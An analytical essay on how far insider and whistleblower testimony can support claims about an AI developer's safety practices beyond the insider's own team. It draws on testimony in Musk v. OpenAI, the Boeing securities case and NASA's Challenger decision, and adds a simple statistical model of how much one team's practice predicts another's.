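# How far insider accounts support claims about an AI developer's practices beyond the insider's own team

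## What insiders claim, and which parts of the company their claims cover

An insider account is a statement about a company's practices by someone who works or has worked there, whether made in court, to the press, to a regulator or in public. Journalists, legislators and campaigners rely on such accounts to judge how AI developers handle the risks of their systems. For example, *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) describes how two non-profit watchdogs combined insider accounts with legal documents and media coverage to question whether OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was committed to safe development. Each insider had worked in a particular part of OpenAI at a particular time, but the watchdogs' conclusion was about the company as a whole.

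Insiders can sometimes draw sound conclusions about a whole company from what they saw in one part of it. For example, someone who ran the company's only release review knows something about every release. But even an honest employee who worked in one research group may know almost nothing about the office that handles customer complaints.

### How an AI developer divides its work

A large AI developer usually has separate teams for research, which trains new models; safety, which studies and limits their dangers; security, which protects the company's systems and model files; and product (or "applied"), which turns models into things customers can use. There are also regional offices and outside partners. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, has run OpenAI's models in its own products, including the Bing search engine, and the two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was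 meant to review frontier models before release.

Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, described finer divisions within the company in Knowledge Distillation's *Inside OpenAI's trust and safety operation*, a podcast interview she gave about two and a half years after joining. She started on the applied side, working on the safety of the API, which lets other firms' software use OpenAI's models. She then moved to policy research. One of its sub-teams, Collective Alignment, studied whose values a model should follow. Over the same period the staff grew from around 200 people to more than 1,000, and specialists took over work that she remembered everyone helping with.

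She also listed the safety steps around a release. Staff filter the training data, then train the model further on human ratings of its answers. They test it for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or knowledge of weapons, and pay outside experts to try to provoke bad behaviour (red teaming). After launch, the company uses automatic classifiers to monitor for misuse. Campbell had helped build some of the capability tests and, in her earlier job, the monitoring. She may also have known the other steps well, but not from working on them herself.

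Outsiders see mainly what the company chooses to publish. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, for example, OpenAI describes its model review and lists the US and UK AI Safety Institutes and the independent testers METR and Apollo as outside assessors. Readers can learn from such a document how the review is meant to run, but not whether a particular team followed it before a particular launch. Most of the people who know are company employees.

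The trial of *Musk v. OpenAI* in spring 2026 showed this dependence. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused its leaders of betraying its founding as a non-profit. His own argument was about motive. He said AI had to stay out of the hands of people trying to make money on it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). His AI expert, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, spoke about the dangers of a race between developers, and OpenAI's lawyers brought out that he was not evaluating the company's specific safety policies, according to AIChief's *Elon Musk’s only expert witness at the OpenAI trial*. His expert on non-profit governance, David Schizer, gave opinions on facts that Musk's lawyers still had to prove, according to the court report in Piedmont Exedra. A jury could learn little from any of this about what OpenAI's teams did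 before a launch, so Musk's side needed witnesses who had been there.

People who work at a company may not know its safety practices. A former employee quoted in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* said details of safety procedures were "very siloed" even inside the company, and could never really tell what the company had promised or who was working on it.

### Scope and basis

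The scope of a claim is the part of the company it covers, which may be the insider's own team, a process that several teams share, another team, office or product, or the whole company. The basis of knowledge is how the insider came to know something, whether by seeing it, reading it in a document, hearing it from a colleague or inferring it. First-hand knowledge comes from what the insider observed or took part in. In a second-hand report, an insider relates what someone else in the company said or saw.

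One answer in a deposition can contain several kinds of claim. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, reports on the testimony of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, in Musk's case. Murati said under oath that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she said no. Murati knows first-hand what Altman told her, but to say what the lawyers had decided she needs some further basis, such as having asked them.

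Even senior insiders can depend on other people's accounts of what happens elsewhere in the company. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, says Altman told OpenAI's board that the joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that the committee had approved only one. Until then, the directors had only Altman's account of what the committee had done.

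A statement that sounds like plain fact can include an inference. Sun Journal reported that, before testing began on GPT-4o, OpenAI invited employees to a party to celebrate the model. An employee who received the invitation knows first-hand that it went out. It may be fair to conclude from this that the launch would go ahead whatever the tests found, but that conclusion needs its own support.

The table sorts examples from OpenAI in this way. Several come from *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, the farewell post by Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that would match or surpass people at most tasks). The examples from Campbell and the former director Tasha McCauley come from their evidence at the trial.

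| Scope of the claim | Saw it or took part | Heard it or read it | Inferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own team | Brundage: his teams started OpenAI's external red teaming | Campbell: OpenAI is going to dissolve her team | Brundage: his teams' work shaped how OpenAI releases models |
| Shared process | Brundage: company policies on publication that he helped to write | Murati: lawyers had cleared a model to skip the safety board, according to Altman | From the early party: the GPT-4o launch did not depend on the tests |
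| Another part of the company | Brundage: the transfer of some of his projects to the Mission Alignment team | Campbell: OpenAI is also going to disband the Superalignment team | Campbell: the new directors lack their predecessors' kind of safety experience |
| Whole company | Campbell: the board fires Altman and takes him back while she works there | McCauley: a "toxic culture", from what the board was hearing | Brundage: OpenAI is not ready for AGI |

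The first-hand example in the bottom row is an event, which staff can experience together. Nobody can watch the working habits of a thousand people, so most of what a claim about company-wide habits covers will nearly always rest on hearsay or inference. But a weaker basis in the table does not always mean weaker evidence. A detailed account that an insider heard from the engineer who ran a test may be better evidence than a first-hand glimpse of the same test.

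Favourable accounts should be classified in the same way. Brundage wrote that he was excited to see OpenAI increase its investment in safety culture and processes, and in the same post he warned that it is hard to be impartial about an organisation while working in it. His praise covers the whole company, so it raises the same questions as a company-wide complaint would.

### Three premises

Suppose a former employee says that her company rushes its safety tests. To get from her statement to the conclusion that it does, a reader needs three premises:

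1. She reports sincerely and accurately.
2. She was in a position to know.
3. What she knows of holds in the part of the company that the claim is about.

If an insider's claim is only about her own team, the third premise is almost automatically true. The argument depends on it most when she saw one team but makes a claim about the company.

If all three premises hold, the claim is true, so its probability is at least the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given both. This is a minimum because she might also be right by luck. With invented values of 0.95 for her honesty, 0.9 for her knowledge of her own team's work, and 0.5 for her team being typical, the product is about 0.43. Proving her honesty would raise it only to 0.45, while raising the third value to 0.8 would bring it to 0.68. In this example, arguing about her motives does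 little to resolve the main uncertainty, which is whether her team was typical.

The premises need different kinds of evidence. Cross-examination, the insider's earlier statements and a second source that did not get the story from her help test whether her account is accurate. Her duties, the company's rules on access to information and court decisions on personal knowledge help establish whether she could know what she claims. Organisational research is useful for the third premise when it compares how much practice varies between teams in one company with how much it varies between companies. Internal documents and outside inspections can sometimes make the third premise unnecessary, because they may show the distant team's work directly.

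### Rosie Campbell's testimony

Campbell testified in Oakland, California, on 7 May 2026 (The Mendocino Voice, 2026), called by Musk's lawyers. The judge had already told counsel that "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (2026). The jury sided with OpenAI, which had argued that Musk sued too late, KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported. The verdict therefore does not establish whether Campbell's account was accurate.

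Campbell's claims about her own team have the best support. Piedmont Exedra reports that she learned in late 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve AGI Readiness, the team that thought about the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. Members could look for other posts at OpenAI, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, and left. Brundage, who managed the team, confirms that it was broken up. He says its economics sub-team would move to the new chief economist, its other members to various teams, and some of its projects to Mission Alignment. The two accounts are less clear on the wider question of whether OpenAI stopped doing the work. Campbell's comment that the mission would be difficult "without that kind of work being done" hints that it did. Brundage's account of the handover counts somewhat against that, although a plan to transfer projects is weak evidence that anyone continued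 them.

Campbell was not on Superalignment, the team that worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. She knew it had closed because she had heard about it. Her secondhand knowledge hardly matters for an event this public, and TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* itself states the closing as fact. It would matter a lot if she had described how the team worked or why the company shut it.

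Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, which reprints part of Business Insider's coverage, summarises Campbell as saying that OpenAI eventually eliminated both of its long-term AI safety teams. Her claim, as reported, covers only those teams and not all of OpenAI's safety staff. TechCrunch mentions a head of preparedness whom the company hired in February 2026, and Obsolete describes an internal group that decides which precautions a model needs.

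Campbell's statement about India is harder to assign to one part of the company. She said Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 there through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Microsoft ran the deployment, but the review was joint, so her claim covers both a shared process and a partner's product. TechCrunch reports the statement without giving a basis for it. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, date the test to 2022 in a letter to Altman. By her own account, Campbell worked on API safety for most of that year, a job that may or may not have exposed her to the board's work. She could have learned of the test from a colleague, an internal document or, later, the newspapers. If she learned of it from the newspapers, her statement adds no evidence to their reports. She said the model itself did not pose a huge risk, but she was concerned about having processes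 that people followed reliably before the technology grew more powerful. One missed review is enough to show that the process could fail, but it doesn't establish how often that happened.

The broadest claim was that OpenAI had changed. She remembered it as "very research-focused" when she joined, with frequent talk of AGI and safety, and said it became "more like a product-focused organization". She saw part of this and inferred the rest. Her own moves within the company could explain the difference, since someone who changes departments may mistake a difference between departments for a change in the whole company. TechCrunch reports that she joined the AGI Readiness team in 2021, but in the podcast she says that she began on the applied side and moved to policy research later. That order supports her claim, because someone who moves from product work to research should hear more talk of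 research, and she reported hearing less.

Growth is a better rival explanation. Suppose 40 of 200 employees work on safety, and later 100 of 1,000 do. A member of staff will hear proportionately half as much about safety, though the number of people working on it has more than doubled. Campbell's impression of a product company would then be accurate but a poor guide to what the safety teams were doing. In her podcast interview, she said that the sense of AGI drawing near had increased a lot since she joined, and that she was relieved to have more established processes. This does not contradict her testimony, since a company can become both more excited about AGI and more commercial. But she was then a current employee speaking in public, before the closings, and both circumstances could have made her more generous.

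In the exchanges that TechCrunch and Piedmont Exedra describe, OpenAI's lawyers disputed what the change meant but did not challenge the closings or the India test. TechCrunch reports that Campbell accepted that building AGI probably required significant funding, but said that creating a superintelligent model without the right safety measures would not fit the mission of the organisation she had joined. In Piedmont Exedra's account, she conceded that commercial products need large amounts of computing power, which was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The two versions are compatible if the mission is to make AGI beneficial, whoever builds it. Quoted alone, the first sounds like a concession to OpenAI, while the second sounds like a refusal to make one. Campbell also had to reconcile her criticism with her support for Altman's return in November 2023. In the Business Insider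 extract, she explains that she had thought his return was the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart, so her support is weak evidence of what she thought of its safety work.

The lawyers then asked about xAI, Musk's own AI company. According to TechCrunch, Campbell conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was superior. The Business Insider extract includes the word "likely" but not "speculative". The comparison helped OpenAI, but it extended beyond the company she had worked for. Her years at OpenAI gave her a basis for at most the OpenAI half of it, and neither report describes any first-hand knowledge of xAI.

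## Whether the insider was in a position to know

Under Rule 602 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, *Need for Personal Knowledge*, a witness may testify to a matter only if there is enough evidence for a jury to find that she has personal knowledge of it. Her own testimony can supply that evidence, so she usually begins by explaining where she was and what she saw. Expert witnesses are exempt and may give opinions on facts that other people have established.

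The witness must have had an opportunity to observe the fact and must actually have observed it, according to the drafting committee's note reprinted in Crushendo's *Federal Rules of Evidence*. An engineer who could have opened a test report but never did has no personal knowledge of its contents. The requirement is otherwise easy to meet. In North Dakota Courts' *Rule 602. Need for Personal Knowledge*, the commentary on an identically worded state rule calls it a matter of competency "only in a most basic sense". A witness who meets the requirement may testify, but the jury may still decide that she was mistaken.

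Courts restrict second-hand reports under a separate rule, the rule against hearsay. With many exceptions, they will not accept a statement made outside court as proof that its content is true, because nobody can test the original speaker. Ingulli (1986), in *Trial by Jury*, lists the safeguards that apply to a witness in person: she swears an oath or makes a solemn affirmation, the opposing lawyer can cross-examine her, and the jury can watch her demeanour. If she is repeating what a colleague told her about a failed safety test, and the colleague had misread the results, questioning her will not reveal the mistake.

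Under Rule 602, Mira Murati could testify that Altman told her the lawyers had cleared the model, but she could not testify that they had cleared it if his word was her only basis. According to the commentary in Tennessee Courts' *Rule 602*, there is an exception for a party's own admissions, which need not rest on first-hand knowledge. A court may therefore hear an executive's damaging statement about his company even if he got the information from his staff. The exception makes the statement admissible but doesn't make the executive's knowledge first-hand.

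Journalists and their readers can use second-hand reports freely, and they would learn much less about AI developers if they refused to. But they still have to allow for the fact that nobody has questioned the colleague who gave the insider the information.

### Competence and credibility

In *Thoughts About A Science Of Evidence*, David Schum, who studied reasoning from evidence in law and intelligence work, distinguished a witness's competence from her credibility. A witness is competent if she had access to what she reports and could understand it. Her credibility depends on her truthfulness, how well she observes, and her objectivity, meaning that she based her belief on the evidence rather than on what she expected or wanted to find. A recruiter who sits in on a meeting about dangerous-capability tests may be credible and have full access, but lack the understanding to report the results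 correctly.

Schum's *Knowledge, probability, and credibility* (1989) treats the assessment of credibility as a cascaded inference, a chain in which each conclusion rests on the one before. If a tester says that a model failed a safety test, a listener has to infer first that she believes it, then that her senses gave her grounds for that belief, and finally that the model did fail. *Tests of testimonial credibility* (1998), a lecture slide based on Schum's work, lists many ways to test such a chain. They include checking the witness's honesty, demeanour and earlier contradictions, but also her expertise, what she was paying attention to, and the conditions and length of her observation, which questions about her motives alone would not reveal.

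An honest witness can fail on access alone, and a small calculation gives an idea of how much that costs. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable it is if the claim is true than if the claim is false. Suppose a former employee says that another team skipped its safety tests. If she could see that team's records, she would say so with probability 0.9 if it was true, and with probability 0.05, through misreading them, if it was false. If she could not see them, she sincerely repeats a rumour, which reaches her with probability 0.3 either way. These values are invented. When she certainly had access, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.05 = 18. When the chance that she had access is only 0.2, the two probabilities become:

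- if the claim is true: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42
- if the claim is false: 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.25

The ratio is now about 1.7. A reader who started at even odds would end up about 95% confident in the witness with access and about 63% confident in the witness who probably lacked it, although both are equally honest. The example assumes that false rumours spread as readily as true ones. Where true rumours spread more readily, a second-hand report is stronger evidence than in this example.

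### City of Livonia v. Boeing

This kind of failure decided a shareholder suit against Boeing. In April 2009, according to the complaint, the wings of the new 787-8 Dreamliner failed a stress test. Boeing announced in early May that the initial results were positive, and its chief executive, James McNerney, and the head of its commercial aircraft division, Scott Carson, later spoke of a first flight in June. On 23 June Boeing cancelled the flight, and its share price fell by more than 10% in two days. To win, the shareholders had to show that the two executives knew their statements were false or were reckless about whether they were true. The law required them to state facts supporting a strong inference of this at the start of the case.

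In *City of Livonia Employees' Ret v. Boeing Company*, the plaintiffs' first complaint referred to "internal e-mails" but named nobody who had seen any, and the trial judge dismissed it. Posner (2013), writing for the appeal court, agreed that such allegations "require a heavy discount", because an unnamed source may be ill-informed, spiteful, misquoted or non-existent.

The second complaint had a source, whom the shareholders' lawyers described as a senior Boeing engineer who had worked on the wing tests and had "direct access to, as well as first-hand knowledge of" the test files. According to the lawyers, those files held copies of messages telling McNerney and Carson that the tests had failed and that the flight might be late. The judge let the case go ahead based on this description.

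Boeing then identified the engineer as Bishnujee Singh, and its lawyers questioned him under oath. He denied almost everything, saying that he had not been doing work for Boeing when the tests took place, had never worked on the 787-8, and had no access to internal messages about its tests. He had worked on a later model, the 787-9, as an employee of a contractor. Karim Mustafa, the lead engineer of Singh's team, declared under oath that Boeing gave access to the test results only to people whose jobs required them. Singh would have needed permission from both Mustafa and Boeing's management to see the files, and Mustafa had not given it. Mustafa could not see the 787-8 files either, because he too was assigned to the 787-9.

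The shareholders' lawyers could have discovered much of this beforehand. Their investigator, Elizabeth Stewart, had told them that she could not verify Singh's account, and the managers he named as his superiors did not match what she could learn of Boeing's chain of command. Nobody showed Singh the complaint, and no lawyer on the case spoke to him until six months after it was filed. According to Morgan Lewis' *Robbins Geller Sanctioned Over Use of False Witness in Case Against Boeing* (2014), Singh had said before the first complaint that he no longer wanted to cooperate. Judge Ruben Castillo sanctioned the law firm in August 2014.

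The trial judge never decided why Singh's story had changed. He may have lied to the investigator, or she may have misunderstood or misreported him. The shareholders argued that he had told her the truth and then lied under oath to stay on good terms with Boeing. Posner objected that they had not explained why he would have cared less about that when he spoke to the investigator. One possible answer is that a confidential source may not expect the company to find out. But by the time of the appeal, the shareholders' lawyer had conceded that he would make little use of Singh at trial. Singh had been their only route to the files. Without him they had no evidence that the messages existed, and their case was no stronger than it had been after the first complaint, so the suit failed. The court did not establish what McNerney and Carson knew, although Posner thought it more plausible that they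 had hoped to fix the wings in time.

Mustafa's declaration is useful because it bears on Singh's access whichever of Singh's two accounts was true. If Mustafa was right, Singh's job could not have given him access to the 787-8 files. A colleague could still have shown him the files or carelessly emailed them to him, and Mustafa may have had his own reasons to stay on good terms with Boeing. Posner called it "highly improbable" that Singh had been involved in the tests or had seen messages to top officials, which is about as strong a conclusion as the evidence supported. The same restriction on access would have weakened Singh's account if he had praised the 787-8 tests.

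### Structural secrecy

Boeing closed those files on purpose, but information can also fail to reach people when nobody is trying to withhold it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this structural secrecy, an idea she developed from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* argues that what happened at NASA was a disastrous mistake, not misconduct.

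Vaughan describes the mechanism in a later chapter published by NASA (2006). Hot gas had been eroding the O-rings, which seal the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, since the second shuttle flight, although the design did not allow for any erosion. Each time, the booster engineers examined the damage, calculated that the seals could tolerate it, and recommended flying again. NASA had a four-tier review before every launch, but the top administrators who sat on it depended on the project groups for engineering information, and the groups told them the erosion was acceptable. An outside safety panel was more independent, but it inspected only from time to time, and safety staff heard about a problem only if engineers had already classed it as serious.

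On the evening before the Challenger launch, 34 people in three places held a teleconference at which worried engineers recommended against flying in the cold. Vaughan reports that others at NASA did not know what was said in it, and that nobody had told any safety representative about it. A NASA safety officer who said the next morning that he had heard of no objection to the launch would have been telling the truth, but his statement would have been almost no evidence that nobody had objected.

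Access did not guarantee understanding either. The engineers closest to the O-rings had seen the erosion, but after years of flights that came back safely, many regarded it as normal. Before the Columbia accident, video of foam striking the shuttle's wing circulated widely within NASA, but most people who saw it did not recognise a crisis. An employee in either position could have accurately described what they saw and still badly misjudged the risk. It is safer to rely on such an insider for the observation and get the risk assessment from someone else.

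Vaughan chose two cases that ended in disaster, so her work does not show how often the division of labour hides a serious problem. It does show that honest, capable staff can be unaware of such a problem even when nobody is conspiring to hide it. In an organisation with specialised teams, such as an AI developer, a colleague's statement that she never heard of a problem is weak evidence that it did not exist, unless news of it would have reached her.

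### Need-to-know restrictions at AI developers

AI developers also deliberately limit some information to staff whose work requires it, mainly to protect trade secrets. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) describes such a need-to-know restriction at OpenAI, called "tenting". Only people who had been "read in" to a project could see its code and data, and the company also restricted conversations between teams. OpenAI used tenting for o1, a model it developed in 2024 under the codename Strawberry. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, only colleagues with clearance could discuss o1 with the people building it.

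These articles retell one Financial Times story, so the number of outlets that carried it adds nothing to its weight. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* shows that the story relied on several unnamed people close to the company. Like other insiders, these people would know first-hand if they were refused access to a project, but they would need a wider view to say that OpenAI handled all its important projects this way. The former employee who called safety procedures "very siloed" gives the report some support, although that remark was about safety commitments, not product secrets.

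The restrictions also changed over time. OpenAI began tightening security in 2024 and sped this up after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. One of the newspaper's sources, quoted by SiliconANGLE, said of the tents that "you either had everything or nothing", but that OpenAI later started giving more people the particular pieces they needed. Two employees with the same job title could therefore have had very different access a year apart. Rosie Campbell's access to information about other teams in 2021, her first year, is a poor guide to her access in 2024, her last.

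Not all technology companies use tenting. Frances Haugen, for example, could read internal Facebook documents about teams she had never worked on. A company's size alone does not show whether its staff were well informed about each other or kept apart.

At Microsoft, the restriction came from a partner, OpenAI. In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that some Microsoft researchers had complained about their limited access to OpenAI's technology. According to the agency summary in Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023), a few selected teams could see a model's code and its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, but most teams could not. Yet Microsoft's legal rights were broad. Microsoft (2026) stated jointly with OpenAI in February that it held an exclusive licence and access to intellectual property across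 OpenAI's models, and the two companies changed their agreement in April (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). A contract of this kind gives the corporation access, but whether a given engineer could look inside GPT-4 depended on her team. Even the corporation may have had to wait, since Windows Central's *Microsoft reportedly lacks the know-how to fully leverage OpenAI's tech* mentions reports that OpenAI was handing over new releases at the last minute.

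How much a restriction matters depends on the claim. A Bing engineer without access to the weights could still know first-hand when Bing began serving a version of GPT-4 to users in India, but she would not know from her own work what tests OpenAI had run on that version. An OpenAI researcher who had run those tests might well have no first-hand knowledge of the date.

### Whether senior people escape the problem

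These limits can also apply to senior staff. Even a chief scientist or a chief technology officer may not see the whole company, though senior people do attend more meetings, read more reports and can demand answers from almost anyone. For some claims they are the best witnesses available. A chief executive, for example, is best placed to know whether he approved a launch date.

Ilya Sutskever's account is a good test of this because few insider accounts have come from anyone so senior or had such large consequences. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist. In 2023 he sent the board's independent directors a 52-page memo, as he confirmed in October 2025 in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. Fortune (2026) reports that he also confirmed at the trial in May 2026 that the memo accused Sam Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one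 another. The board removed Altman in November 2023.

Part of the memo was about a dispute between Altman and another executive, Jason Kwon, over GPT-4 Turbo and the Deployment Safety Board. *Ilya Sutskever's OpenAI deposition* (2025) reports that the screenshots Sutskever used as evidence of the dispute all came from Murati, and that he never spoke to Kwon. He had suggested several people the directors might want to interview, but did not know whether they had interviewed them. Asked whether relying on second-hand knowledge had been a mistake, he said it can be very useful but is "an invitation for further investigation". Later in the deposition he said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

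The account could still be true. Murati was closer to the dispute, and a screenshot is better evidence than a remembered conversation. But on this point a reader of Sutskever's memo was relying on Murati and her selection of messages. Sutskever was senior enough to check with Kwon himself, but he did not. Under Rule 602, he would be in the same position as the engineer who never opened the report.

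Senior insiders can also lack access to other teams' work. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* states that tenting walled off even senior staff from one another, depending on the project. Mustafa led an engineering team but could not read the files of the team working on the neighbouring model. NASA's top administrators were entitled to see anything they liked, but the project groups gave them a summary. Senior people tend to know more about decisions and less about the work behind them. If the claim is that staff cut a safety test short, the person who ran the test is usually the better witness.

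### What thirty whistleblowers knew

There is some evidence that whistleblowers are usually well informed. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample of 30 cases from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one by the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group, and the other on Wikipedia. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and at least 90% had "complete" knowledge of the wrongdoing. More than half the cases involved organisations with over 10,000 employees, so the size of these organisations had not prevented the whistleblowers from finding out.

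A whistleblower counts as having "complete" knowledge here if she was aware of the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, for example that mass fraud was going on, even if she didn't know how much money was involved. Someone could also have complete knowledge of a fraud in one division and no idea how the others behaved, so the figure provides little support for claims about a whole company. Beri and Baker worked from interviews, academic sources and press articles, typically spending 90 to 180 minutes on a case. Such sources often date from after an investigation, and may make a whistleblower's knowledge look more complete than it was when she first spoke up.

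The sample contains only successful whistleblowers and leans towards famous ones, as the researchers acknowledge. This could greatly inflate the 90% figure for complete knowledge, because people who know the facts are more likely to succeed. Suppose that 1,000 employees report wrongdoing, of whom 200 know its general scope and 800 have seen only a fragment or heard a rumour. If 45 of the 200 and 5 of the 800 succeed and become well known, then 90% of the well-known whistleblowers had complete knowledge, although only 20% of those who came forward did. These numbers are hypothetical, but the dataset doesn't rule out a gap this large. The sample is also small, so even for famous and successful cases the figure is imprecise. If exactly 27 of the 30 had complete knowledge, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 73% to 98%.

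Beri and Baker also cite a figure from a population not filtered for success. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and made awards to 47 whistleblowers, fewer than one for every 500 tips. This ratio doesn't measure how many tipsters were ill-informed, because an award depends on a penalty and an accurate tip may never lead to one. The rate at which insiders in general know what they are talking about lies somewhere between these two very different figures. Neither narrows it down much, so whether an insider was in a position to know has to be assessed case by case.

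### Questions that establish access

Readers can judge whether an insider was in a position to know mostly from ordinary biographical details, which a reporter or lawyer can ask for without discussing the insider's motives. Singh's case shows how quickly the answers can settle the question.

- What was her role, and who employed her? A contractor employed Singh, and his team worked on a different model.
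- On what dates did she hold the role, and when did the events happen? Singh said he was not doing work for Boeing when the tests took place. At OpenAI, the dates also help determine which access rules she was under.
- Which systems could she open, and did she open them? For a tented project this means asking whether she was read in, and when.
- Which meetings did she attend? Someone who took part in the Challenger teleconference can say who objected and what the managers replied.
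- Which documents did she see? She should be able to give a rough date and author, and to say whether she read the document itself or a summary of it.

An insider may have good reasons not to answer all of these questions in public, since the details could identify her or breach a confidentiality agreement. A journalist can still ask them privately and publish the general basis for her claim. Company records such as access logs and calendars can confirm many of the answers, but the company usually controls them and may release only those that suit it. If she got the information from a colleague, the next step is to ask the colleague the same questions.

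## How much one team's practice tells about another's

Even if an insider is honest, well placed and right about her own team, readers may still not know how the rest of the company works. The third premise, that what she knows of also holds in the part of the company her claim is about, needs its own support. Her team's practice provides some, and how much depends on how much more alike two teams in one company are than two teams in different companies. Seeing one team is as good as seeing them all if every team at a developer follows the same routine, but it is no help in judging another if the developer's teams differ as much as teams drawn at random from the whole industry.

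### A model of teams inside companies

A simple statistical model puts numbers on this. Give every team a practice score, for instance from 0 to 100 for how fully it completes its safety tests before a launch. Each score is the sum of three parts:

- an overall mean, m, across all teams at all companies
- a company effect, which every team in a company shares and which varies between companies with variance τ²
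- a team effect, which belongs to one team only and has variance σ²

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Both effects average zero, and a team's own effect is unrelated to its company's. The company-wide share, ρ, is the part of all the variation among teams that comes from differences between companies:

ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If the insider's team scores x, the best linear prediction for a second team in the same company is:

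m + ρ(x − m)

The best straight-line prediction of another team's score is the industry average plus a fraction ρ of the gap between that average and the score of the insider's team. Two teams in one company share only the company effect, so the covariance of their scores is τ². The slope ρ is that covariance divided by the variance of the known score, which is τ² + σ².

As an illustration, suppose the industry average is 70, the standard deviation among teams is 20, and ρ is 0.2. The total variance is then 400, of which 80 lies between companies and 320 between teams in the same company. If a former employee accurately describes a team that deserves a score of 30, the predicted score for another team at her company is 70 + 0.2 × (30 − 70) = 62. Her account lowers the estimate for the other team by only eight points, even though her own team is 40 points below average. Similarly, an accurate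 account of a team that deserves 95 raises the estimate by only five points, to 75.

Accounts from more teams are worth more. If k teams have an average score of x̄, that average replaces x in the formula, and the weight on it becomes:

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Averaging k teams leaves the company effect unchanged, but the team effects partly cancel, so the variance of their average falls to σ²/k. With ρ at 0.2, the weight is 0.20 for one team and 0.56 for five. Five teams with an average of 30 would lower the prediction for a sixth to about 48. The table gives the weight for other values.

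| ρ | One team | Two teams | Five teams | Ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

More witnesses from the same team help much less. Each may misjudge the team's score slightly, and averaging their reports reduces that error. If one member's report has an error variance of 200, the weight on it is 80 / (400 + 200) = 0.13. With five members whose errors are independent, the weight on their average rises to 80 / (400 + 40) = 0.18. Adding more members can bring the weight close to 0.20, but no higher, because that is the weight we would give the team's true score. Even if five colleagues make it nearly certain that their team cut its tests short, the estimate for another team will change little.

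If scores follow a bell curve, the same figures give rough probabilities. About 16% of all teams score below 50. If one team in a company scores 30, the chance that a second team there scores below 50 is about 27%. If five teams average 30, the chance for another team is about 55%. In the earlier example of a former employee who says her company rushes its tests, the third premise had a probability of 0.5. On these figures, it would take four teams averaging 30 to justify a probability that high.

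A claim about the company's average is easier to support than a claim about one distant team. From the scores of enough teams, a reader can work out the average almost exactly. But even if the reader knew the company effect perfectly, an unseen team's score would still have a standard deviation of about 18, against 20 for a team at an unknown company. The insider's own team also tells the reader more about the average in a small company, because it makes up a larger share of it. If there are only five teams, the weight on hers in predicting the company's average is 1/5 + 4/5 × 0.2 = 0.36.

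The model treats every pair of teams in a company as equally related, although two teams under one manager are probably more alike than two on different continents. It assumes that the insider's team is not the worst in the company. If the insider spoke up because it was the worst, the other teams would be better than the formula predicts. The model also needs a value for m, and readers disagree about it. Someone who already believes that most developers cut their tests short will learn less from hearing that one more team did.

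### What organisational research has measured

Survey researchers face a similar problem when they ask one manager, known as a key informant, to describe an entire firm. In *Conducting Interorganizational Research Using Key Informants*, Kumar, Stern and Anderson (1993) noted that other researchers had recommended using several informants, but that studies of relations between organisations still tended to use one. They examined two likely reasons, that it is hard to choose suitable informants and hard to get them to agree, and suggested procedures for both. Disagreement is hard to interpret because one informant may be wrong, or both may be accurately describing different parts of the firm.

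*What drives key informant accuracy?* (2012) pooled 127 studies from six marketing and management journals that had supplemented informants' answers with other data, and analysed eight data sets with several informants each. It related accuracy to the subject of the question, the informant, the organisation and the industry, and used the results to advise when a second source is most needed. *Using single informants to study group choice* covered 104 group purchasing decisions in organisations. A model that applied majority rule to data from several members predicted the decisions significantly better than a model that relied on one person. *An empirical assessment of key informant approaches in quantitative organizational research* notes that even senior informants have limited reliability, especially on complex subjects, yet many studies use only chief executives and senior managers.

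These studies give good reason not to base a claim about a company on one person's account. But they measure the informant's overall accuracy, so they don't distinguish someone who misjudges the company from someone who correctly describes an atypical part of it. Estimating ρ requires scores for many teams at many companies.

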